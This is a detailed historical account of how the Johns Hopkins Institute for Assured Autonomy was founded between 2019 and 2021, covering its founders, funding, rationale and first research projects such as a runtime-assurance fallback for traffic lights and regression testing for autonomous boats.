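# The founding of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, 2019 to 2021

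## The university, the laboratory and the start of the institute

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) is a research institute of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, Maryland. Its researchers develop ways to make sure that machines and programs that act on their own are safe, secure and reliable, and they study the policies that should govern them. The university's Whiting School of Engineering in Baltimore and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland, run the institute jointly. APL is a large defence research centre that works mainly for the US government.

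### Autonomy, assurance and the trouble with testing

*IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an undated survey by Wang and Englander for the institute's managers and for policy makers, defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions alone or under very little human supervision. It defines assurance as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected". A machine that has caused no accident so far may simply have been lucky, so justified confidence requires evidence that it was not.

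In a February 2022 release from Johns Hopkins APL, Lanier Watkins, a cybersecurity scientist there, described a spectrum of autonomy. At level one a person has to intervene directly, while at level four the machine creates and approves its own rules.

In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, the founders' own account, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) imagine a delivery drone that uses its camera to find the porch and sets down a parcel without a pilot choosing the spot. It might mistake the window of the children's room for the porch and crash through the glass, or drop the parcel on the cat. The drone would be assured if its operator could give a neighbour or an aviation regulator good grounds for expecting neither accident. LaPointe and colleagues also want a system to withstand deliberate attack (small changes to a stop sign can make image-recognition software misread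 it), to behave predictably among people and older machines, and to benefit everyone in society, including the most vulnerable.

Suppose the drone runs a fixed program in which engineers have written every rule. Wang and Englander describe the usual way to gain confidence in such a system. Designers work with specialists to list nearly everything that could go wrong, design around those failures, and test the system in conditions close to real use. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a given property, can also cover some of the program. If designers cannot fix a fault, they can narrow the conditions in which the system may operate; aircraft autopilots have long worked within such limits, on runways and in open air. This process is slow and expensive, but it can leave users fairly confident that regulators will accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024)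 argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

A drone that learns is harder to vouch for. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets how it tells a porch from a window. The procedure runs the software on thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts its internal numbers until the answers are mostly right. The result is usually too complex for anyone to read, so an engineer who watches the drone land correctly on a hundred porches cannot tell from the code whether it will land correctly on the next, which may have a glass front or a covering of snow. Similarly, Cara LaPointe, the institute's co-director, told Donaldson in *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, a trade-magazine profile, that a system trained in the Caribbean may fail in the Arctic because its training data came from a different environment. Some systems also keep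 learning after delivery, as Wang and Englander point out, so the program in use is not quite the one that passed the test. And when several capable systems interact, they can produce effects that designers find extraordinarily hard to foresee.

Engineers have responded partly by changing what they test for. LaPointe told Donaldson that a tester can put a deterministic system in a particular mode and check that it does what it should. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which APL developed with the US government, instead runs a vehicle's decision-making software in simulation and searches for the scenarios at which the vehicle's behaviour changes, so that testers learn where safe operation ends. Testers have used it to check whether uncrewed boats follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

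The Computing Research Association published notes from a workshop on assured autonomy (CRA 2020), in which participants acknowledged that it may be impossible to verify that a given system is safe enough. Their fallback was runtime assurance, in which software monitors a system while it operates and keeps its behaviour within safe bounds, for instance by switching to a simpler and safer controller when failure seems likely soon.

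### A school and a defence laboratory

The Whiting School is one of the university's nine academic divisions. Its staff teach undergraduates and graduate students and publish most of their research openly, as engineering faculties generally do.

APL is a research and development division without the duties of an academic department. The university has operated it since 1942, when the US government was mobilising university scientists for the war. Under the founding director, Merle Tuve, its staff developed the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. They had expected the laboratory to disband at the end of the war, but the Navy then asked them to find a defence against guided missiles, and the laboratory became permanent. The Navy still sponsors it, and its staff do both classified and unclassified work. *The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory*, from the Pentagon's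 research and engineering office, lists four main areas of sponsored work: air and missile defence, asymmetric operations, force projection and space science. APL also builds and operates spacecraft for NASA, including the probe that struck the asteroid moonlet Dimorphos in 2022 to test whether a collision could shift its orbit.

APL had an operating budget of more than $1.9 billion in October 2020, according to *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (2020), Johns Hopkins University's advertisement for the institute's first executive director. According to more recent figures, the budget is about $2.09 billion, and APL had more than 8,800 staff as of 2025.

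Johns Hopkins APL's *Critical Contributions to Critical Challenges* describes the laboratory as the largest university-affiliated research center (UARC) in the country. A UARC is a non-profit research center that belongs to a university and maintains engineering and technical skills particularly important to the US Department of Defense. The department can award it contracts for that core work without competition. In exchange, the center must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and maintain a long-term relationship with its sponsors. It may compete for other scientific work unless its contracts forbid this. UARC status therefore gives APL steadier access to defense funding than an ordinary contractor has, and closer obligations to the department than an engineering faculty would normally take on.

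Apart from the institute, the Whiting School and APL were linked through teaching. The school runs part-time graduate programmes that are open to APL staff and the public, and many of the teachers are APL scientists and engineers. A joint institute went further because it would put professors and defence researchers in charge of the same research programme.

### From idea to institute

The institute has no single founding date. Johns Hopkins appears to have published no founding announcement or charter in 2019 or 2020, so the order of events has to come from press releases, a set of slides, a job advertisement and short biographies, nearly all of them from Johns Hopkins or people who worked there.

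In October 2020 Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation's AI and Autonomous Systems* credited the vision behind the IAA to Anton (Tony) Dahbura of the university and John Forte of APL. Dahbura was executive director of the Johns Hopkins Information Security Institute and a research scientist in the university's computer science department. Forte had spent ten years in the US Army and Army Reserve, joined APL in 2010, and managed programmes in cybersecurity and secure communications before he became deputy head of the laboratory's homeland protection work. He also sat on the advisory board of Dahbura's Information Security Institute, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *John Forte*.

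Their shared field was security, and the earliest descriptions of the institute emphasise it. When Johns Hopkins APL announced in May 2019 that Forte would head homeland protection, it added that he had helped to guide the development of the IAA, which "will focus on research at the crossroads of autonomous systems and cybersecurity". The conference biography gives the subject as the safety, trust and security of connected devices, infrastructure, AI and robotics where they converge. Neither description mentions ethics or public policy, which were both part of the institute's programme by October 2020. Two biographical notices are weak evidence, but they suggest that the plan widened over time.

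It is less clear who first led the institute. LaPointe is a former naval officer with an engineering doctorate on the navigation of autonomous underwater vehicles. Donaldson dates her start as co-director to January 2019. But the conference biography calls Forte "Founder and Co-Director", and Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, from May 2021, names Dahbura and LaPointe as the leaders since the institute's inception. Forte's biography is undated, but it lists the deputy's post that he left in May 2019, so he probably held the title early on and LaPointe then replaced him. That would fit a January handover. However, Donaldson gives the same date for the start of LaPointe's job as a programme manager at APL, and the date may apply only to that job.

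By late summer she was using the title in public, if the likely date of one event is right. Johns Hopkins APL's *The Future of Humans and Machines*, the programme for a day-long forum on assuring AI, lists her as the IAA's co-director among speakers who included the dean of the Whiting School and the director of APL. A notice on the online forum LessWrong, *APL AI Safety Conference*, gives the date as 29 August. Neither gives the year, but the positions the speakers held point to 2019.

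In *JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy*, a slide presentation from February, Dahbura and LaPointe (2020) reported that a spring workshop on assured autonomy had drawn 150 participants from the Whiting School and APL. This was very probably the internal Hopkins conference that APL later dated to 2019. The same year, according to Donaldson, the IAA formed a partnership with the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the trade association of the drone and robotic-vehicle industry, to bring researchers and developers together with users and regulators to work on assurance. AUVSI had members in the defence, civil and commercial markets and represented companies and professionals from more than 60 countries, so the partnership gave the new institute an audience well beyond the university. LaPointe gave a keynote at the association's annual conference, held online in October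 2020.

APL dates the university's $30 million commitment to 2020, although Dahbura and LaPointe had already reported a smaller commitment in their February slides. The first ten research projects began in early 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021).

Johns Hopkins still treated the institute as unfinished after projects had begun. The October 2020 advertisement described it as a new enterprise that the university, the school and the laboratory had jointly established, and directed applicants to information about its "current formative state". In 2021, LaPointe and colleagues still described a formative stage, during which the two co-directors prepared for an executive director. APL announced that appointment in May 2021. The founding can be dated to 2019, when the institute had leaders, a conference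 and an industry partner, or to 2020, when it had a budget and research in progress. The case for 2019 relies more on later recollection.

The internal conference expanded beyond the university in 2020, when Watkins chaired the Workshop on Assured Autonomous Systems, one of the security and privacy workshops of IEEE, the international association of engineers. His co-chair was Howard Shrobe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Chris Rouff of APL and Reza Ghanadan of Google organised the programme. The pandemic forced the workshop online. Four of the fifteen scheduled papers had lead authors from Johns Hopkins, and the rest came from Vanderbilt University, Stanford, a NASA research centre and elsewhere. The keynote speaker, Sandeep Neema, managed research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. He and Ghanadan had both been on the programme of APL's August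 forum.

The workshop looks like the step between the Hopkins gathering and a larger one, though the organisers did not present it as an IAA event. The same four people led the larger event, the IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy, which the IAA launched with APL and IEEE and scheduled for 22 and 23 March 2022, again online. LaPointe told APL that people working on different aspects of assured autonomy tended to be cut off from one another, and that she wanted the conference to bring them together to find the gaps in their knowledge.

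## The case made for the institute: society and defence

People at Johns Hopkins gave two reasons for setting up the institute. The public would not get the benefits of autonomous machines until someone could vouch for them, and the armed forces could not rely on such machines without knowing when they would fail. LaPointe, Dahbura and two APL colleagues, David Silberberg and Amber Mills, argued the first point at length in 2021. The second point comes mostly from papers that APL staff wrote about AI in general.

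### The founders' argument

LaPointe and colleagues open with a story set in 2035. A household robot wakes Jake Lawton, a Baltimore police officer. He takes pills that manage his blood pressure and send readings to his medical record, and a driverless bus collects his children. Then he learns of a shooting at the city's Penn Station. Security cameras with facial recognition have already identified two gunmen and three possible victims, and an automatic locking system has shut the gunmen into one part of the building. Lawton's self-driving car reroutes other traffic to clear its path, and he launches a drone to survey the scene. Officers and machines that have trained together soon catch the gunmen.

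The founders then ask what could have gone wrong. The delivery drone might crash through the children's window. Criminals might buy the data from Lawton's pills, steal his identity and disrupt police work. He might forget that his blood-pressure device is past its expiry date and trust its false readings. The car might drive to the wrong place, or the locks might trap the victims with the gunmen. Or the public might distrust autonomous machines so much that nobody puts them into service.

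They argue from the story that autonomous systems are entering every sector, so failures like these will matter to nearly everyone. Nobody, they say, can vouch that the systems are always safe, secure, ethical and reliable, and no technological "pixie dust" will make them so. In their view, dealing with the problems piecemeal, as people do now, will not work because the technology, its surroundings and the rules that govern it affect one another. They conclude that Johns Hopkins should become a leader in studying all three together.

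The claim that nobody can vouch for these systems is the best supported, although "always" sets a standard that even airliners don't meet. The founders' more useful point is that, with software that learns, the boundary between the conditions in which it works and those in which it fails is unclear. They made that judgement in 2021, and AI has changed enormously since, but the problem remains. In *Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers from Vanderbilt, Purdue, George Mason and other universities wrote that users cannot see how complex models reason and that the models' predictions carry no safety guarantees. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon to test AI in quick, repeated cycles that keep pace with the technology. The New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, discussed evaluation metrics for models that must act alone in changing circumstances, and proposed a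 new national AI research institute costing $80 million to $100 million over five years.

LaPointe and colleagues support their criticism of piecemeal work less well, since they give no example of a piecemeal fix that failed. The locks at Penn Station could serve as an example. Even if engineers had tested the camera software thoroughly and it almost never mistook a victim for a gunman, the locks could still trap someone who ran into the sealed area a few seconds after the cameras had checked it. Testing the cameras also cannot settle whether software should be allowed to lock people in at all, or who is responsible for the deaths if it does so wrongly.

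The founders divide the work into three fields, which they call pillars. Technology covers the machine itself. Ecosystem covers whatever the machine operates among, including people, older equipment and other autonomous machines. Policy and governance covers the means by which a society turns its norms and priorities into requirements for the machines. Each of the founders' four requirements for an assured system belongs to one pillar. They do not match the failures in the story to the requirements, but most of the failures fit somewhere:

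| Requirement | Pillar | Failure in the 2035 story |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and reliable in uncontrolled surroundings | Technology | The drone hits the window; the car goes to the wrong place |
| Secure and resilient under attack | Technology | Criminals get the data from the pills |
| Predictable among people and older machines | Ecosystem | Lawton relies on an expired device |
| Ethical and beneficial to everyone | Policy and governance | The public rejects the machines (a loose fit) |

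The locks relate to every row. The last row is the weakest, because no machine in the story harms anyone while doing exactly what its designers intended. For instance, the station's cameras scan faces, and nobody objects.

LaPointe gave Donaldson a better illustration of why policy belongs in the programme. As a student she worked on the Fijian island of Yadua, where a motorboat had given the islanders easy access to the main islands. The boat did what people wanted, but it also helped to move the island from subsistence towards a cash economy. That shift disrupted the traditional arrangements for managing common resources, an effect that testing the boat alone would not have revealed.

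The article argues that Johns Hopkins should lead mainly because the matter is urgent, quoting Merle Tuve's wartime line that the time to act "is shorter than we think". LaPointe came closer to giving a reason for Johns Hopkins to lead in October 2020, when she told Johns Hopkins APL that government investment had driven technology during the Cold War and the space race, but that industry increasingly drove it now. If so, a university might do work that companies have little incentive to pay for, though she did not draw that conclusion.

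### The defence case

Ashley Llorens, who ran APL's Intelligent Systems Center, wrote about trust in the same issue of the laboratory's technical journal, with LaPointe among his co-authors. Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Future Defining Innovations*, describe over-trust as giving a system tasks that it cannot perform reliably, which is dangerous, and under-trust as withholding a task that it would clearly do better than the best alternative, which is wasteful. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

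In space, trusting an autonomous system too little can be dangerous as well as wasteful. If the Parker Solar Probe, an APL spacecraft, turned its unprotected side towards the Sun, it would have about ten seconds to recover. A radio signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, so the probe has to correct itself.

According to Llorens and colleagues, military operators face a particular difficulty because they need some idea of the surroundings and mission stages in which a system can do its job. People describe conditions with words such as "day" and "night", while a machine registers them as statistical patterns in its sensor readings and interprets those patterns using parameters that may have been set by training. A crew might therefore clear a drone for daytime use and then lose it in a dust storm at noon.

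In 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight at the end of a contest run by DARPA. A pilot flying with software this skilled would still need to know its abilities well enough to hand over control at the right moment, and the software would have to take account of what the pilot and the commander intended.

APL had put trust at the centre of its AI plans a year earlier. The *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (January 2020), by a team that Llorens led and that included LaPointe, described an intelligent system in five words: perceive, decide, act, team and trust. A machine might perceive its surroundings, choose and carry out a course of action, and work well with people, yet still fall short if people could not have suitably calibrated confidence in it. The team emphasised trust because it was a key requirement in the applications that mattered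 most to APL and its sponsors.

The team also acknowledged a trade-off between trust and performance. Drone software that can choose only among a few scripted manoeuvres is easier to train and to trust, but the restriction limits how well the drone can fly. Software with direct control of the aircraft may find better manoeuvres that nobody foresaw, but people will find it harder to trust.

"Safe and assured operation" is one of four long-term goals in the roadmap, alongside autonomous perception, superhuman decision-making and close teamwork between people and machines. As of January 2020, the team aimed to develop assured components in the first three years and groups of machines that could resist attack in the following seven. It put moral reasoning and goals that stay in line with human intent more than ten years away, and expected the work on human intent to take decades.

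Much of the worry was about attacks. APL researchers had shown that a small patch worn by a person could make a computer vision system classify the person as a teddy bear. An enemy could also corrupt the data a system learned from, or find out enough about how it worked to hide objects from it. A shortage of data added to the worry, because training an image classifier often took millions of labelled pictures, and only a few hundred were available for some defence problems.

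The IAA appears late in the roadmap, in a passage on AI safety research. The team first explains that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies will need secure and robust AI, then introduces the institute as a way to speed up research on AI safety and trusted autonomy. This would lead a reader to see the IAA as part of the answer to a military problem, whereas the founders' article mentions military systems only in passing.

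According to the same passages, academics who studied AI safety had concentrated on threats to human survival, and APL wanted to bring their work closer to the problems of building real systems. APL's August forum on assuring AI had brought the two groups together. Its speakers included Max Tegmark, director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. One panel debated whether to "go fast or go slow".

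### What computer scientists had already proposed

Specialists agreed on much of this. The Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association, held three workshops on assured autonomy in 2019 and 2020. The programme in CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* (2019) lists panels on security, certification, policy and human trust, and on uses from transport to defence. LaPointe attended all three workshops, Dahbura went to the second, and Llorens helped to organise the series. The consortium's conclusions are therefore not an independent check on those of Johns Hopkins.

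*Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records what people said at the first workshop, in October 2019. LaPointe spoke there of three pillars, one of them for policy. APL's May notice had not mentioned policy, so it had entered the institute's plan within five months. She also argued that engineers make policy whenever they trade security against privacy in a design, whether or not they think of it that way.

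Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gave an example that supports her argument better than anything in the 2035 story. A self-driving car has a green light, but a bus blocks its view of the crossing. It can slow to a crawl, drive on and risk hitting a pedestrian, or use video from a car across the street that has a clear view. The video makes the crossing safer, but it also records the pedestrian. If the sender blurs the pedestrian's face, the receiving car has more trouble checking that the video is genuine, and a forged feed could cause a crash. A team working only on safety would choose the raw video and leave privacy to others. Heather Roff of APL objected that engineers should not assume they had to choose between safety and privacy when they might design for both, which is another reason for the specialists to work together.

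The participants also found that calibrated trust mattered well beyond the military. Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital described a pump that delivers a painkiller when the patient presses a button. In his example, a relative presses it while the patient sleeps. The alarm sounds, but the nurse responds slowly because she has answered many false alarms, and the patient dies of an overdose. Goldman suggested that a system could monitor two signals, stop the pump if both were abnormal and call the nurse. The nurse has good reason to under-trust the current alarm, and a more reliable machine would give her reason to trust it more.

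The defence panel explained why military systems were harder to assure. Signe Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory said that research robots typically ran for about two hours and could fail often, whereas military systems might run for months and a mistake could be catastrophic. In 2014 a defence working group had identified 26 research challenges in verifying autonomous systems. New challenges were appearing faster than researchers could solve the old ones, and the group had no funding of its own.

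Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) summarised the workshops in *Assured Autonomy* that October, the year before the founders' article appeared. They used nine headings for what Johns Hopkins grouped into three pillars, and warned that neglecting any one of safety, security and privacy could hold back the other two. They went further than the founders on regulation. They described a circular problem in which autonomous systems need assurance before anyone can deploy them widely, but nobody can complete that assurance until the systems are in wide use. They also asked who is responsible when a person and a machine share control and no one can tell which was at fault.

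They cited a survey, mainly about aerospace, with 132 responses from universities, industry and government. Academics rated machine learning as the most important topic to teach. Respondents from industry and government saw more urgent needs in safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification, and only 30 per cent of them were confident that new recruits were ready for work in autonomy. The founders could have used those figures to make a fair argument for joining an engineering school to a laboratory that builds systems for the government.

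Others reached much the same diagnosis as Johns Hopkins, often with its staff taking part, but Johns Hopkins contributed an organisation to act on it. When Topcu and colleagues complained that the country had no national research programme on assurance, the IAA already had money and research teams at work.

### One institute and two kinds of user

Topcu and colleagues started from much the same premises as the founders but recommended a network of institutes that research sponsors would coordinate. The members of a network could specialise, provided that they talked to one another. LaPointe and colleagues themselves concede that no single institution or sector can bring about a trustworthy autonomous future. So the evidence supports joint work across the three pillars, but it does not show that one institute has to house all of them.

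Some useful work also needs only one pillar. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, from the Pentagon's technical archive, describes a research programme that built a toolbox for assuring systems that learn, and its summary lists only technical work. LaPointe made a similar point to Donaldson about driverless cars. People like to debate whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone, she said, but engineers first have to build a car that perceives its surroundings well enough for the choice to arise. The case for a single institute probably rests on convenience, since colleagues who share a budget may notice a clash between safety and privacy while they can still change the design. The founders do not compare that benefit with what a network could offer.

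The civilian and military aims overlap considerably. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Applying AI Safety & Ethics Today with Ashley Llorens & Francesca Rossi* (2019), Llorens imagined robots searching a building during a police operation or a terrorist incident. Their software might recognise 200 kinds of object but encounter one it had never seen, or it might have to judge from a partial view whether a person was hostile. Police officers, soldiers and anyone trapped inside would be safer if the robots could recognise situations they couldn't handle.

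Topcu and colleagues nevertheless called the mix of civilian and military uses a complication, because it was unclear whether autonomous systems would uphold the same values in both. They did not pursue the point, but the Johns Hopkins papers contain at least two places where civilian and military aims conflict, one of which is openness. A regulator or a neighbour needs to know where a delivery drone's software fails, and Topcu and colleagues wanted developers to be transparent with regulators and the public. An enemy could use the same knowledge about a military system to hide from it, which is the attack that APL's team warned of in the roadmap.

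The other is human control. LaPointe and colleagues want people to understand what an autonomous system is doing and to be able to override it. Johns Hopkins APL's goals for the following ten years included groups of machines that act faster than people can, for example to defend themselves against a missile raid while also protecting the country from ballistic missiles. People would have too little time to override such machines. The roadmap team recognised that giving machines this authority was controversial, above all in weapons, and wanted a framework of "values, ethics, and mission objectives" to limit what they could do. It did not explain which should prevail when a mission objective conflicted with values or ethics.

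## The $30 million commitment and the first ten projects

LaPointe and colleagues describe the $30 million that started the institute as an "internal investment" from the office of the Johns Hopkins president, so the founders did not have to find a military or commercial sponsor before research could begin. According to Johns Hopkins APL, ten research projects received $6.5 million over two years, an average of $650,000 each, or $325,000 a year. That money probably came out of the $30 million, in which case it made up about 22 per cent of the total.

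The $30 million commitment was modest for Johns Hopkins. In 2020 the university put APL's annual budget at over $1.9 billion, a rate at which the laboratory would spend $30 million in about six days.

Johns Hopkins does not seem to have published what period the $30 million was to cover or how it planned to spend the remaining $23.5 million. At the pace of the first two years, projects alone would have taken about seven years to use it up. LaPointe and colleagues mention other plans that would have cost money, including large demonstrations of assurance tools in driverless vehicles, safe cities and health care. The executive director's job came with the rank of Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, and a separate university programme underwrites recruitment to that rank, so the director may have cost the institute less than one would expect.

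### Choosing the projects

The IAA invited proposals from across the university and chose ten. David Silberberg, the institute's research director, led the effort with LaPointe, Dahbura and a wider research team. The announcements do not give the number of proposals or the selection criteria, so it is unclear how competitive the selection was.

Every project had at least one leader from the Whiting School and one from APL, and the driverless-car project had two more from the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health. In all, 21 people filled 24 leadership roles. Marin Kobilarov of the Whiting School helped lead two projects. Philippe Burlina of APL and Yinzhi Cao of the Whiting School also helped lead two each, working together on both.

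LaPointe and colleagues sort the projects by pillar as follows:

| Pillar | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Explaining deep learning | Show people why a system made a decision, through causes, rules or short texts |
| Technology | Comparing software versions | Find the conditions in which an update makes a system worse |
| Technology | VALUES | Combine learning, physical models and formal verification to keep uncrewed vehicles safe |
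| Technology | Visual object recognition | Make image recognition more resistant to tampering and obstruction |
| Technology | Risk-sensitive learning | Train systems, such as surgical robots, to take account of risks to people |
| Ecosystem | RADICS | Switch infrastructure from a learning controller to a conventional one when failure looms |
| Ecosystem | Airspace operations | Manage the traffic of drones flying below 400 feet |
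| Policy and governance | Driverless-car policy | Design policies using traffic simulations and opinion surveys |
| Policy and governance | Fairness and privacy | Improve diagnosis for under-represented patients and protect personal data |
| Policy and governance | Social navigation for robots | Help robots to move through offices and hospitals without breaking social norms |

Policy got less attention than it appears to from the table. The fairness team mainly planned to write algorithms. The robot team planned to simulate some policy options, but most of its work was on navigation, which would have fitted just as well under ecosystem. So only one of the ten projects was mainly about policy, although the founders had argued that policy needed study alongside the technology. The airspace team did promise to recommend policies and safety standards as well as build software.

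Most of these aims come from an article that APL published about a year into the work, when the teams could mainly describe what they hoped to achieve. If the VALUES project succeeded, for example, autonomous systems would be able to "guarantee safe performance in increasingly complex situations". Published papers allow a comparison between hopes and results for RADICS, the work on software versions and the driverless-car project.

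### RADICS: a fallback for traffic lights

RADICS stands for Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems. Computer scientists had proposed runtime assurance in 2020 as a fallback for systems that nobody can fully verify in advance, and the RADICS team tried it on traffic lights. A learning controller can adjust the lights to the traffic and usually does better than a fixed timetable, but it may fail badly in conditions that were missing from its training. *RADICS*, a 2021 paper by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, describes a way to keep most of the benefit while limiting the failures. The IAA's name is on the paper's first page.

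Their design runs two controllers side by side, the learning system and a simple timer that makes each car wait at most once at an intersection. Each proposes a command. A monitor measures how close the road network is to failing, for instance by tracking the average speed of the cars. A decision module uses the learning system's commands while the network is far from failure. It switches to the timer if traffic deteriorates so far that the timer will need the remaining margin to prevent failure, and switches back once traffic has recovered. Control engineers had published the basic scheme in 1998.

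The monitor reacts only after traffic has slowed. If the unusual conditions last, control can also switch back and forth, because the timer clears the jam and the learning system then causes another. The team therefore added a second monitor to give earlier warning. They intended it to examine the internal workings of the learning system and estimate how certain each decision was, but they built a simpler version. Every ten seconds, it used the recent inflow of cars to simulate the next 100 seconds of traffic. The timer took over if the actual or predicted average speed fell below 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h. It kept control for at least a minute and until both speeds were above 5 metres per second.

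The team tested RADICS in a simulated grid of four intersections with eight entry roads. They trained the learning system for about a week on a steady flow of 500 cars an hour on each road. The test began with 17 minutes of the same traffic. For the next five minutes the flow dropped to 100 cars an hour on seven of the eight roads, and then normal traffic returned for 20 minutes. The table gives the average speeds in metres per second:

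| Controller | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal traffic again | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Learning system only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Learning system, timer and first monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| RADICS, with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The learning system failed when 70 per cent fewer cars were on the way in, which should have made its task easier, and it took a long time to recover. Over the whole test, RADICS kept traffic moving about 5 per cent faster than the timer and 7 per cent faster than the learning system, but during the unusual five minutes it was 14 per cent slower than the timer. A city would therefore benefit only if such episodes were fairly rare, and the researchers chose how often they occurred in the test and how long they lasted.

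Wheatman and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary. They acknowledged that they had not trained the learning system enough, and they tested only one kind of unusual traffic, chosen because the system handled it badly. The results show that the switch can work, but not how often a well-trained controller would need it. The test measured average speed, which reflects congestion, so it provides little evidence about crashes. It also covered only four simulated intersections, whereas LaPointe and colleagues had "city-scale" infrastructure in mind.

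RADICS also has limits that a bigger test would not remove. It needs a fallback that is either provably safe or already acceptable to the people who rely on it. It also works only where no single decision can cause total failure, which the team noted probably rules out self-driving cars. This would also rule out the founders' delivery drone, since one bad decision could send it through the children's window. The method suits traffic lights because a jam builds up gradually, leaving time to switch to the fallback.

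The team planned to try a larger grid and build a monitor to measure how closely current conditions resembled those in training. Tamim Sookoor, the project's leader at APL, returned to the subject with Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues in a two-page conference paper, *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). Engineers were still studying the underlying weakness in March 2026, when *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) examined how well learned traffic signals cope with changing demand. It used a signal layout that matches the controllers on real streets.

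### Finding what an update breaks

When engineers fix a fault in software, they sometimes break something that used to work, which is called a regression. They normally check for regressions by rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change. An autonomous boat can meet so many combinations of speed, angle and traffic that a fixed set will miss most of them.

The IAA's project on this problem paired Kobilarov with Paul Stankiewicz of APL, who was writing a doctoral thesis under Kobilarov's supervision while working full-time. *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) describes their method, and Stankiewicz's thesis, *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (2022), gives a fuller account. The people, subject and dates match the IAA project, but the formal link is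 weaker than for RADICS. A federal database lists a National Science Foundation award for the paper, and in his thesis acknowledgements Stankiewicz credits APL's financial support but doesn't mention the institute.

The method compares an old version of the software with a new one. Each version steers a simulated boat through many encounters with other vessels. Every encounter gets a score of up to 1 for reaching the destination, staying out of danger and obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. A statistical model predicts which kinds of encounters will score low, and the method runs more simulations of those and fewer of the easy ones.

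This leaves the two versions with results from different encounters, so their scores can't be compared directly. Stankiewicz fitted a model to each version's scores and used it to predict how that version would have done in the other's encounters. Subtracting the old version's score from the new one's gives an estimated change for every encounter. Finally, he grouped the drops in score by severity and by the conditions in which they occurred, giving the engineers a ranked list of places to look.

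Stankiewicz tried this on navigation software for a 29-foot inflatable boat. In 3,000 simulated encounters with one other vessel, the original software caused no collisions, and it scored below 0.9 in only 5 per cent of the range of conditions. It did worst when a fast vessel that was ignoring the rules overtook the boat on a nearly parallel course. The rules required the boat to hold its course until the other vessel had clearly failed to give way, and by then there was little room left.

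To fix this, he let the boat exceed its normal speed in an emergency. The new version did better in those encounters, but the comparison showed a new fault. If the other vessel approached at 11 to 12 metres per second, at an angle between overtaking and crossing, the boat accelerated until it was beside the vessel at about the same speed. It then wavered between passing in front and turning a full circle, while the other vessel in effect herded it along. A tester who reran only the encounters that had gone badly before would have seen an improvement and might well have approved the update.

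The predictions were accurate, with an average error of 0.015 in the estimated change, and 2.9 per cent of the results fell outside a range expected to hold about 95 per cent of them. But the case study varied only three features of an encounter, partly to keep the results easy to interpret, and a simulation can reveal only faults that it models. The update was also just a demonstration, since nobody at the time wanted the boat to exceed its normal speed. Stankiewicz took the real boat through 14 encounters in the Chesapeake Bay, with virtual ships in place of other vessels, but those trials tested its navigation, not the comparison of versions.

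Even so, this is the most convincing of the three results, because the method found a fault that the update had introduced and that its designer had not expected. The method also treats the software as a black box, so testers could in principle use it on a learning system that has changed since its last test.

### Public support for driverless cars

The driverless-car team promised to simulate traffic and policies in a Baltimore community, survey public opinion, and combine the two in a policy framework. Three of the four leaders had written together in 2019 about testing automated vehicles and building trust in them, so the IAA was probably backing an existing collaboration.

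The survey appeared in a journal four years after the project began, as *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2024). All four leaders co-wrote the article, which does not mention the IAA. The team does not seem to have published the Baltimore simulation.

In May and June 2022 the researchers surveyed 2,265 adults from a panel designed to represent the US population. They first asked whether people would support fully self-driving cars on the streets of their community, and 26.4 per cent said that they would. Respondents, who could not go back and change that answer, then read a short statement that such cars could make trips very cheap, or even free, for people who have trouble getting around. When asked again, 49.7 per cent supported the cars if older adults would widely use them, 50.5 per cent if people on lower incomes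 would, and 54.3 per cent if people with impaired vision would.

The rise is large, but the design makes it hard to interpret. Every respondent read the same favourable statement, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have changed their answers because the survey made it obvious which answer the researchers hoped for. The second set of questions also described a different situation, in which the cars already served people who needed them, so a respondent could say no to the first question and yes to the second without changing their mind. Nobody checked whether the new support lasted beyond the survey.

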